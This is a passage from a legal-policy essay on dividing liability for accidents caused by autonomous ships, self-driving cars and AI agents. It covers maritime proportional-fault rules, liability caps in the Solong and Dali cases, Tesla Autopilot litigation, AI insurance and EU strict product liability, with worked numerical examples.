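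Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says Florida's cap on punitive damages is calculated from the compensation left after the reduction for fault. On that reading, the cap would be about $128 million, and it would also have fallen with every point of fault the jury moved from Tesla to McGee.

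Tesla has since settled at least two other fatal cases on undisclosed terms:

- Johna Story, 71, was helping to direct traffic around crashed cars on an Arizona highway in 2023 when a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system hit her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver.
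- Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck parked across a California highway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that the settlement came less than two months before a trial set for 26 October 2026.

No jury will now assign percentages of fault in the second case, which would have been an especially useful test because the driver and the software both failed to respond to the same obvious obstacle. Data from the car reportedly indicated that Mendoza Martinez had generally kept contact with the steering wheel, though this does not prove that he was watching the road. The judge had also found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, and a driver who believed the name might be less blameworthy than one who knew the system's limits.

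### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the firm behind it.

The best-known test of this idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, driving itself under the supervision of Rafaela Vasquez, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had been looking at a phone. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

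The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures, weak oversight of its test drivers and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

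The outcome fits Elish's pattern, since only the person nearest the machine was convicted. But Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. The criminal case could not divide fault between Vasquez and Uber, because a criminal court decides whether each defendant committed a crime.

In a civil case, Uber would have to pay for Vasquez's negligence as the employer, and it settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. A private driver such as McGee has no employer to pay. If jurors blame such a driver too much, the manufacturer owes less and the victim must try to collect more from someone who may have little money.

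Both kinds of error would matter in the running example. If jurors were too hard on the remote supervisor and moved 10 of the developer's 15 points to the operator, the operator would bear $600,000 that should fall on the developer. The skipper's share would stay the same. If jurors instead gave all 15 of the developer's points to the software, then had to remove the software and scaled up the other shares in proportion, the skipper's share would rise from 60% to about 71%. That would cost him about $635,000 more, although his conduct had not changed.

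## Turning percentages into payments

Each party at fault bears its percentage of every loss in the collision, including its own. In the running example, the skipper lost $5 million and the operator lost $1 million. The developer lost nothing, so it can owe money to the others but cannot receive any.

| | Skipper's loss | Operator's loss | Total borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper (60%) | $3.00 million | $0.60 million | $3.60 million |
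| Operator (25%) | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | $1.50 million |
| Developer (15%) | $0.75 million | $0.15 million | $0.90 million |
| **Total** | **$5.00 million** | **$1.00 million** | **$6.00 million** |

Each party bears the part of its own loss that its own fault caused, which leaves four debts. The operator owes the skipper $1.25 million, and the developer owes him $0.75 million. The skipper owes the operator $0.6 million, and the developer owes the operator $0.15 million.

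| | Receives | Pays | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | $2.00 million | $0.60 million | +$1.40 million |
| Operator | $0.75 million | $1.25 million | −$0.50 million |
| Developer | Nothing | $0.90 million | −$0.90 million |

A reviewer can check the result in two ways. The net positions must add up to zero, because the payments only move money between the parties. Each party's loss after the payments must also equal its percentage of the combined loss. The skipper lost $5 million and received $1.4 million, so he bears $3.6 million, which is 60% of $6 million. The easiest mistake is to apply the percentages only to the larger loss, which would give the skipper $2 million and leave out the $0.6 million he owes.

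A British collision court treats the freighter as one party, so the operator would pay the skipper the whole $1.4 million and then claim $0.9 million from the developer. If that claim succeeded in full, everyone would end up in the same position as in the table.

### The same accident under other rules

| Rule | Skipper's net position | Skipper bears | Operator and developer bear |
|---|---|---|---|
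| Proportional fault | +$1.4 million | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Equal division between the ships | +$2.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Bar on claimants at or above 50% of the fault | −$0.6 million | $5.6 million | $0.4 million |
| All-or-nothing bar | Zero | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |

The skipper gets $600,000 more under equal division than under proportional fault, although he was the more careless party. Under a 50% bar, he recovers nothing for his own loss and still owes the operator $600,000, because the operator was only 25% at fault and can claim. The all-or-nothing bar is slightly better for him, because it also stops the operator's claim.

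A bar also makes some percentage points worth far more than others. Every point is worth $60,000 under proportional fault. With a 50% bar, a skipper found 49% at fault could claim $2.55 million for his loss, but at 50% he could claim nothing. Mock jurors rarely moved their percentages across such a bar, though lawyers would still have good reason to fight over that one point.

### When the developer cannot pay

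If the developer is insolvent and uninsured, someone else must bear its $0.9 million share, and the rule on shared liability determines who.

| Rule | Operator pays skipper | Skipper pays operator | Skipper's net receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1.25 million | $0.60 million | $0.65 million |
| Proportional reallocation | $1.47 million | $0.71 million | $0.76 million |
| Joint and several liability | $2.00 million | $0.75 million | $1.25 million |
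| Freighter treated as one party | $2.00 million | $0.60 million | $1.40 million |

Under several liability, the skipper goes $0.75 million short on his claim, and the operator loses the $0.15 million that the developer owed it.

Proportional reallocation scales up the other two shares, to about 71% for the skipper and 29.4% (25 ÷ 85) for the operator. The operator therefore pays $1.47 million of the skipper's $5 million loss.

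Under joint and several liability, the operator must pay the full $2 million that the skipper can recover. The skipper must likewise cover the developer's share of the operator's loss, so he pays the operator $0.75 million instead of $0.6 million. Some American states would not apply the rule here, because they reserve it for a defendant with most of the fault and the operator has only 25%.

Reallocation seems fair between strangers, but the operator chose the developer, and could have checked its finances and demanded proof of insurance before installing the software. The skipper could do neither, yet reallocation leaves him with most of the developer's share. Treating the freighter as one party is better because it puts the whole shortfall on the operator. For AI agents on land, a court could reach the same result by making the deployer pay the developer's share whenever the developer cannot.

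### Damage to property and injuries to people

The 1910 Collision Convention does not explain why it treats property damage differently from death and injury, but shipping contracts probably account for much of the difference.

Suppose the freighter was also carrying $1 million of someone else's cargo, and the collision ruined it. Under the Convention, the cargo owner can collect 60%, or $600,000, from the skipper. The cargo owner would have to seek the other $400,000 from the freighter's owner, and may never recover it, because contracts for carrying goods have long excused a carrier for its crew's mistakes in navigation.

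In an American court, the cargo owner can collect the full $1 million from the skipper. The skipper then adds this payment to the losses he shares with the freighter and recovers $400,000 from its operator. The operator thus pays indirectly for cargo damage that its contract excused. American carriers tried to avoid this with a clause requiring cargo owners to repay them, but in 1952 the Supreme Court refused to enforce it against ordinary shippers. Several liability avoids the problem because the skipper owes the cargo owner only his own share, and the carriage contract determines whether the carrier owes the rest.

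Cargo owners can also insure their goods and spread the cost over many voyages, but a sailor's family is in a much weaker position. Article 4 of an earlier French draft, held by the National Library of New Zealand, ruled out joint liability for property but had no separate rule for death or injury. The negotiators seem to have added that protection later.

If the collision had caused a deckhand $1 million of injuries, the deckhand could collect all of it from the operator. The operator would then have to recover the skipper's $600,000 share and would bear that loss if the skipper was bankrupt. Under the British act of 1911, as published in the Irish Statute Book, joint liability did not affect a shipowner's right to limit what it paid, so an injured person could collect from the owner only up to the legal cap.

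The distinction between property and injury suits some AI accidents. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, for example, should not have to work out which firm is solvent. But the distinction works badly when an AI agent deletes a neighbouring shop's records. The loss is not an injury, yet the shop has no contract with anyone responsible and may never have thought of insuring against it. For AI agents, it would make more sense to ask whether the victim had a real chance to bargain or insure. A firm that bought the agent could fairly be left with several liability, while a bystander should be able to collect in full.

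### Why shipowners can cap their liability

A shipowner may owe less than its percentage because of *limitation of liability*, a legal cap on what it must pay for all the claims from one accident. Most major maritime nations outside the United States apply a 1976 convention, which many have updated with higher limits. The cap rises with the ship's tonnage. If the claims exceed it, the claimants share the capped amount in proportion to what each is owed. Some claims are exempt from the cap, including salvage claims and oil pollution claims covered by separate treaties.

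People defend the cap as practical rather than fair to victims. Lord Denning said "there is not much justice in this rule" and regarded it as public policy justified by convenience (Carey, 2024, *Pushing the limits*). The modern argument is that an owner with unlimited exposure might find no insurer, or might pay so much for insurance that the price of shipped goods would rise.

The cap would not help the operator in the running example. Courts set off the two ships' claims first and apply the cap to the balance, which here is $1.4 million. Under the limits that took effect in 2015, the cap on property claims for a ship of up to 2,000 tons is 1.51 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $2 million, and it is higher for larger ships. The cap matters when a ship does damage far out of proportion to its size.

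### The *Solong* ruling

The container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast on 10 March 2025. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel and had been visible on the *Solong*'s radar for over half an hour, but the *Solong* held a collision course at 16 knots. One of the *Solong*'s crew died, and a jury later convicted its master of gross negligence manslaughter. gCaptain reports that he received a six-year sentence.

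The tanker's owners wanted to break the cap. Under Article 4 of the 1976 convention, they had to prove that the loss resulted from the shipowner's personal act or omission, and that the shipowner either intended such a loss or acted recklessly, knowing it would probably result. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, Baker ruled in May 2026 that the tanker's owners had no realistic prospect of proving this, and refused to let the point go to trial.

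Baker relied on a 2021 IMO resolution that describes the cap as "virtually unbreakable" and requires something worse than gross negligence to break it. The master's conduct does not count, however bad, unless he is also the owner, so the claimants needed evidence about the people who controlled the owning company. They suggested that the manager ashore who handled safety reports must have known how the master sailed, but Baker held that passing information to the decision-makers did not make the manager one of them. He found no basis for alleging that the company's directors knew a collision was probable and did nothing, and he refused to keep the case going so that the claimants could search the owners' documents for such evidence.

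The tanker's owners won one argument. The *Solong*'s owners had said that "such loss" meant this particular collision, so the claimants would have to prove that someone foresaw a collision with the *Stena Immaculate* itself. Baker held that foreseeing a collision with another ship was enough. On the *Solong* owners' reading, a shipowner who ordered his crew to ram a ship would have kept the liability cap if he did not know in advance which ship they would hit.

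The lawyers in the case could find only one English decision in which a claimant had broken the 1976 cap. It concerned the *Atlantik Confidence*, whose crew sank the ship at the request of the man who controlled the company that owned it.

The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the *Solong*'s total liability cap at around $20 million, which has to cover all claims for the tanker, its cargo, salvage and the crew. A court may therefore find the *Solong* 100% at fault and still leave the tanker's owners to bear most of their loss.

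A shipowner could still lose the cap when AI makes the decisions on board. Carey expects the cap to be unbreakable because nobody will be able to find a personal fault, which goes slightly too far. Baker accepted that an owner could lose it by recklessly continuing to employ a master known to navigate dangerously. The same reasoning would cover a director who read that the freighter's software had turned late in a dozen encounters, realised that a collision was likely, and kept using it. A fleet's logs could make such knowledge easier to prove than knowledge of a master's habits, but they would also give a company a reason to keep the reports from the board.

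Breaking the cap can also do a claimant little good. The 2021 resolution sets the test at the level of misconduct where an owner loses its insurance, so a claimant who meets it may be able to collect only from the shipowner's own assets.

### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

The container ship *Dali* lost power on 26 March 2024 and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. The United States is not a party to the 1976 convention, and its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 ties the cap to the ship's value after the accident. The cap can be very low, but it is easier to break than the convention's, because it no longer applies if the negligence that caused the accident was within the owner's "privity or knowledge".

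The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, tried to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They agreed to pay the state of Maryland $2.25 billion, about 51 times as much, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The state concluded that it could not get more after considering the companies' available insurance. The settlement may cover only about half the cost of a new bridge, which the ABA Journal reports could be $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

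Nobody knows whether the cap would have survived. *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that the workers' families and others settled days before the civil trial was due to start in June, and Judge James Bredar postponed it indefinitely. Prosecutors had charged Synergy companies and a technical superintendent in May. According to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse*, the criminal trial will begin in October 2027 and may reveal more about what the managers knew.

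On 25 August, Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost business, extra shipping costs and lost tax revenue, for a reason that had little to do with fault or the cap. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that the judge applied a 1927 Supreme Court precedent, under which a claimant generally cannot recover economic losses from damage to property it has no ownership interest in. The city can still sue over a water main under the river. A court therefore has to decide which losses the law recognises before it applies any percentages. The ownership rule could exclude much of the harm from AI agents that operate computers, since they often cause financial loss without damaging anything the victim owns.

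The dispute has now moved to the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, whose position resembles an AI developer's. American investigators traced the blackout to one loose signal wire and, according to the attorney general, found the builder at fault. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that Maryland will pursue the builder, keep the first $50 million it recovers, and split the rest equally with the ship's owner and operator, with the companies' share capped at $2.25 billion.

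Under *McDermott v. AmClyde*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a maritime defendant that does not settle owes only its own percentage of the damages, whatever the others have paid. If a court applied that rule and found the builder responsible for 20% of a $5 billion loss, the builder would owe $1 billion. Maryland would keep $525 million of that, and the owner and operator would get $475 million back. In practice, the victim would be bringing a recourse claim for the owner and operator.

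Their own lawsuit against Hyundai shows why they might prefer this. A court ruled on 3 August that the case belonged in another forum, as The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* reports. The companies have since asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. The deployer of a foreign AI system could face the same obstacle.

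### How shipowners insure each other

Shipowners insure most of their liability to third parties through *protection and indemnity clubs*, mutual insurers they belong to. Twelve clubs in the International Group cover most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club pays the first part of a large claim, all the clubs share the next part, and reinsurers cover the layers above. If the money still runs out, the clubs can demand extra payments from their members.

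The *Dali* strained this system more than any earlier accident. Rosanes (2026), in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, reports that the clubs had set aside more than $2.8 billion for the claim by September 2026. The claim had used up their main reinsurance and reached a further layer they had never needed before. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs covered the gap until it agreed. They had $6.8 billion in combined free reserves and did not have to ask shipowners for extra money. For 2026 they raised the programme's limit to $3.35 billion.

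Smaller collisions also involve the ships' own insurers. English hull policies traditionally cover three quarters of an owner's liability to the other ship, and the owner's club usually covers the rest. Insurers normally calculate the liability under these policies as if each owner had paid the other in full. They therefore use the gross debts of $1.25 million and $0.6 million, even though one owner pays the other only the difference.

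The clubs' rules usually require a member to pay a claim before being reimbursed, so victims of a bankrupt owner may be unable to collect. British law stops a club from relying on this rule against people claiming for death or injury, but not against those claiming for property.

AI firms could form similar clubs, and members would have a reason to check each other's safety because they would share the cost of claims. But pooling works best when losses are independent. Ships rarely sink for the same reason on the same day, whereas one bad model update could cause accidents for every customer at once. An AI club would need large reserves or outside reinsurance, and might have to limit how many members rely on the same model.

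### What AI insurance covers in 2026

The insurance available for AI agents is a patchwork of older policies and a few new ones. Policies differ, so the table shows only the usual pattern.

| Type of policy | What it usually covers | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and damage to property | Purely financial loss, and generative AI if the insurer excludes it |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service | Injury and damage to property |
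| Cyber | Hacking, data breaches and the cost of restoring systems | An authorised agent's ordinary mistakes |
| AI performance cover | Losses when a system does worse than an agreed standard | Harm from a system that performed as tested |

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. For professional and management liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. But in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected.

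The freighter operator's marine insurance already covers negligent navigation, though the operator should check that the policy allows remote supervision. The developer may be less well covered, because its professional policy might exclude damage to ships and its general policy might exclude faulty software. An exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply to a navigation program, but the parties could dispute this if the program used a language model to interpret radio calls. The operator should read the developer's policy before signing the contract, because its recourse claim may be worth little if the developer's insurance doesn't cover the loss.

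### Whether AI firms should have a cap

The Comité Maritime International notes that the 1976 convention does not cap the liability of shipyards or equipment manufacturers. If liability moved from shipowners to technology firms, those firms therefore could not generally limit what they owe. Carey reaches the same conclusion about AI developers, and adds that a company running a remote control centre may also lack a cap unless it has enough control over the ship. Carey would extend the cap to companies running these centres so that claimants can be sure insurance is in place.

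The case for capping a developer's liability is strongest at sea. A victim whose recovery is limited by the shipowner's cap will look for a defendant without one, as Maryland is doing with the *Dali*'s builder. A small navigation company could face a claim for billions over a program it sold for a few thousand dollars a month. If insurers refuse to cover that risk, the victim can collect only what the company owns, which could be less than a capped but insured claim would pay.

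The case for capping liability is weaker for AI in general. A cap saves money for the firm that can correct the design and moves the loss to people who cannot. Large developers can also afford to pay far more than a small shipowner can.

Choosing a basis for the cap is hard because software has no obvious equivalent of tonnage, which is a rough guide to the harm a ship can do. A developer's revenue indicates its ability to pay, and the number of copies in use indicates how often an error may recur, but neither indicates how bad one accident could be.

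The maritime cap applies separately to each *distinct occasion*, which Carey points out will be hard to define when one control centre watches a whole fleet. Suppose a faulty update causes 200 accidents, each costing $2 million, and the developer's cap is $20 million. If each accident is a separate occasion, the developer owes $400 million. If the update counts as a single occasion, the victims share $20 million and recover 5% of their losses.

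A legislature that wants a cap should therefore apply it to each accident separately, require insurance for the full capped amount, and exclude claims for death and injury. The cap should also be easier to break than the *Solong*'s, so that a developer loses it by continuing to sell software after its own tests or accident reports have shown a serious danger. Until insurers offer cover on those terms, a cap would mostly reduce what victims receive.

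## Whether strict liability would do better

Under proportional fault, a victim recovers nothing when nobody was at fault, and may recover nothing when an AI agent malfunctions for reasons nobody can identify. Under strict liability, the owner or the developer would pay in both cases. Several lawyers have proposed strict liability for autonomous ships, and European law already has a version of it for defective products.

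### Collisions without a proven fault

Suppose the freighter in the running example swerves in clear weather and hits the fishing vessel. The skipper still loses $5 million and the operator $1 million. Under the 1910 Convention, the skipper's compensation depends on what the court can establish.

| The court's finding | Article | What the skipper receives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ship was at fault | 2 | Nothing |
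| The cause remains in doubt | 2 | Nothing |
| An unidentified software error was the freighter's fault, and the skipper did nothing wrong | 3 | $5 million |
| Both ships were at fault, but nobody can establish the degrees | 4 | $2 million, after paying half of the freighter's loss |

The CMI group suggested dividing liability equally after an unidentified programming error. This works only if the other ship was also at fault, because Article 4 begins "If two or more vessels are in fault". The group also suggested an equal split when neither ship is at fault, which does not fit that wording.

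Articles 2 and 4 are compatible because Article 2 applies when the cause is in doubt, and Article 4 applies when it is unclear how much each ship was at fault. An innocent skipper who can prove that the freighter's software failed should therefore claim the whole $5 million under Article 3 rather than accept an equal split.

The treaty's history supports this reading. According to a paper in the records of the lower house of Belgium's parliament, some countries had split the loss in half when the cause was doubtful, while others had divided it according to the ships' values. Article 2 replaced both rules, so a court that split a loss in half because it doubted the cause would be reviving one of them.

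A judge can sometimes resolve the doubt by inference. The CMI group gave the example of a car that hits a tree on a straight, empty road early in the morning, from which a court may conclude that the driver fell asleep. English law has a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which Carey suggests using for autonomous ships. It applies when the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and such accidents do not ordinarily happen if people take proper care. The doctrine fits a freighter that swerves into a visible boat on a clear day, but does not fit well when a freighter turns slightly late in a crowded strait. Carey would use it to put the burden of proof on the shipowner, but the Convention bans legal presumptions, so in a collision case a court can only be allowed, not required, to draw the inference.

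Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar rule for American negligence claims against AI developers. A claimant who proved a clear malfunction could go to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. A malfunction might be conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. The rule would help claimants who cannot find an independent expert, since many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access.

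Proportional fault does not help when the software met the required standard. The CMI participants asked whether autonomous ships would make it more common for nobody to be liable. IUMI's *Collision liability and autonomous ships* argues that fault will become less predictable, because people will make the relevant decisions long before the collision and courts will have to judge them by general principles of management instead of the Collision Regulations. That probably goes too far, since a ship's track will still show whether it followed the Regulations. But in some collisions neither side will be at fault. Letting each owner bear its own loss makes sense after a storm, which neither caused, but is harder to justify when the loss results from software that one owner chose and profits from.

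### Strict liability for autonomous ships

*Tortious Liability for Autonomous Marine Vehicles Collisions* (Mwakisoma and Ma, 2025) proposes making manufacturers, operators and owners liable regardless of fault, because fault is hard to attribute when no human is involved. Carey's narrower proposal would make only the shipowner strictly liable, up to a cap, when software controls the navigation.

Carey compares an autonomous ship to a dog, which cannot explain why it bit someone. English law makes owners pay for some of the harm their animals do even if they took reasonable care. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can replay a ship's decision, but not a dog's, with one input changed. Carey's better argument is that nobody knows whether autonomous ships are safer than crewed ones. Researchers have estimated how many accidents human error causes, but they have no figures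 for how many collisions crews prevent. Carey would therefore treat autonomous ships as dangerous until someone proves they are safer.

Carey also reports three arguments from another maritime lawyer, Barış Soyer. Dividing fault among everyone who worked on complex software would be slow and expensive. Software that keeps learning may act in ways its designer never intended. People may accept autonomous ships more readily if they know victims will receive compensation.

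Maritime law already makes tanker owners strictly liable for oil pollution. A 2002 treaty also makes carriers strictly liable for passengers' deaths and injuries in shipping accidents, up to 250,000 units of account per passenger, unless the cause was something like war, an exceptional natural event or sabotage. Above that amount, a carrier can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. Carey considers a similar arrangement practical for collisions. But passengers and the owners of polluted beaches rarely help cause the accident, whereas the other ship in a collision often does.

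One of the CMI participants' objections is that the 1910 Convention is based on fault, so a country bound by it could not make the owners of autonomous ships strictly liable for collisions. Article 1 requires courts to settle compensation for collision damage under the treaty's own provisions (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*, 1910). If countries want to change the rule, the group would prefer a protocol, which they could adopt without leaving the existing treaty. The objection does not apply to manufacturers, because the Convention covers the liability of ships. Countries could therefore make manufacturers strictly liable, as Mwakisoma and Ma propose, without amending the treaty.

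Another objection is that full strict liability would be unfair. If the freighter did everything right and the skipper ignored it, the skipper would still recover $5 million. An owner could also have to pay for an accident that no crew could have prevented, even though the owner of a crewed ship would owe nothing on the same facts.

The participants also worried about penalising people who adopt technology to reduce risk. Suppose that, even with proper care, a crewed ship causes an average of $300 of harm to others per voyage and an autonomous ship causes $200. If only the owners of autonomous ships are strictly liable, they pay the $200 and the owners of crewed ships pay nothing. An owner who would otherwise save $150 per voyage by switching to an autonomous ship will keep the crewed one, even though it is more dangerous.

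Making both kinds of ship strictly liable would remove this penalty, but each owner would then have to pay for the other's whole loss. In the running example, the skipper would receive $5 million and pay $1 million, even though he was more careless. Carey quotes the maritime lawyer Nicholas Healy on the reverse case, in which a fishing vessel is 20% to blame for a collision with a supertanker. The fishing vessel's owner could owe the full cost of heavy damage to the supertanker and receive only the much smaller cost of repairing their own vessel.

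### Reducing the payment for the victim's fault

A compromise is to make the autonomous ship's side strictly liable but reduce the payment if the victim was at fault. The table shows what the freighter's side would pay towards the skipper's $5 million loss. It leaves out anything the skipper owes for damage to the freighter.

| Facts | Proportional fault | Full strict liability | Strict liability reduced for the skipper's fault |
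|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side at fault | Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cause unexplained | Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Only the skipper at fault | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| Skipper 60% at fault, freighter's side 40% | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |

The compromise differs from proportional fault only when neither side was at fault or nobody can explain the collision. It therefore protects innocent victims without rewarding careless ones. Some CMI participants thought it would answer the complaint of unfairness, but others pointed out that it would still conflict with the Convention. It would also favour crewed ships over safer autonomous ones, because only the owners of autonomous ships would be liable without fault.

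The rule is harder to apply when the software was faultless and the skipper made a small mistake. If the court compares only fault, the skipper is entirely at fault and receives nothing, losing the whole benefit of strict liability. If the court compares how much each ship contributed to the collision, it might reduce the payment by only 20% or 30%. A legislature should explicitly choose the second method, since judges who are used to comparing faults may otherwise adopt the first.

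### The European product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules unless the directive allows it.

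The makers of a product and of its defective component can both be liable, so an injured person could claim against the shipbuilder or the developer of the navigation software. A firm that sells another company's product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. A ship's operator generally counts as one only if it substantially modifies the ship or its software.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. This excludes many of the losses that AI agents cause.

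| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A deckhand's injuries | Yes |
| Damage to a family's sailing boat | Yes |
| Damage to a fishing vessel that the skipper uses only for work | No |
| A shop's business records, deleted by an AI agent | No |
| Money lost because an AI agent ordered too many goods | No |

The skipper in the running example could not use the directive to recover the $5 million, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the skipper also took his family out on the boat, he might be able to claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that the directive does not cover lost money.

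#### Proving a defect

A product must provide the safety that people are entitled to expect and any safety that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and whether the product can keep learning after its sale. A product is not defective merely because the manufacturer later releases a better version.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

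If the claimant has proved a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical difficulty makes proof excessively hard, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have it presumed. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help most with unexplained errors. If the freighter swerved into the fishing vessel for no apparent reason and injured a deckhand, the court would presume that the product was defective even if no engineer could find the error. The 1910 Convention would not allow a presumption of fault in a claim against the freighter's owner for the same injury.

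A manufacturer can still avoid liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. It might use this defence when a learning system behaves in an entirely unexpected way. But it cannot avoid liability merely because the defect appeared after the sale, if the cause was a software update within its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

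#### Several wrongdoers

The directive makes firms jointly and severally liable when they are responsible for the same damage. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what they owe, but the victim's own fault may.

Suppose the freighter's late turn was a defect, and a deckhand on the fishing vessel suffered $1 million of injuries. The developer would owe the deckhand the full $1 million, even though the skipper was 60% at fault and the operator 25%. National law would determine what the developer could recover from the skipper and the operator. If the skipper had suffered the injuries instead, a court could reduce his claim for his own fault. A 60% reduction would leave $400,000, and the developer would owe all of it because the operator's fault does not reduce the developer's liability.

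The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm. But neither a contract nor national law can limit what a firm owes the injured person, so an EU country could not cap a developer's liability for these claims.

*Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor). Directives generally bind governments rather than private firms, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's older product law.

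#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept liability based on fault but made it easier to prove a link between that fault and an AI system's output, partly through disclosure orders and presumptions. It could have helped claimants recover some business and financial losses that product liability law excludes. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

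The debate has since revived. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms that may contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing the rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison does little to support new rules, because product law already covers exploding chargers. A stronger example would be a small firm that loses money because of another company's AI agent and cannot prove why the agent failed.

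### Care and the amount of activity

People can reduce accidents by being more careful or by doing less of a risky activity. Economists often argue that negligence rules encourage only care, while strict liability encourages both. Proportional fault has the same weakness as negligence rules, because a party that took proper care pays nothing.

Suppose a freighter operator can make up to four voyages a week. A precaution that costs $100 per voyage reduces the expected harm to others from $500 to $200. It prevents $300 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so a reasonable operator would take it.

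| Voyage | Profit before safety and accident costs | After paying for the precaution | After also counting the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $900 | $800 | $600 |
| Second | $500 | $400 | $200 |
| Third | $250 | $150 | −$50 |
| Fourth | $150 | $50 | −$150 |

Under negligence, the operator takes the precaution to avoid liability and makes all four voyages, because each is profitable even after the $100 cost. Under strict liability, it still takes the precaution, but it must also pay for the remaining harm, so it makes only the first two. The total benefit is then $800 a week instead of $600.

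But under strict liability, a careful skipper recovers every loss and so has no financial reason to fish less often in a busy shipping lane. A rule that only moves money between the operator and the skipper cannot make both of them bear all of the remaining $200 of harm. Strict liability therefore works best when changes in the AI side's activity would prevent more accidents than changes in the victim's.

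#### Strict liability for the most advanced AI

Some American writers would apply strict liability to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing these models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which people are liable even if they took reasonable precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* also argues that a negligence rule is not enough when a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care.

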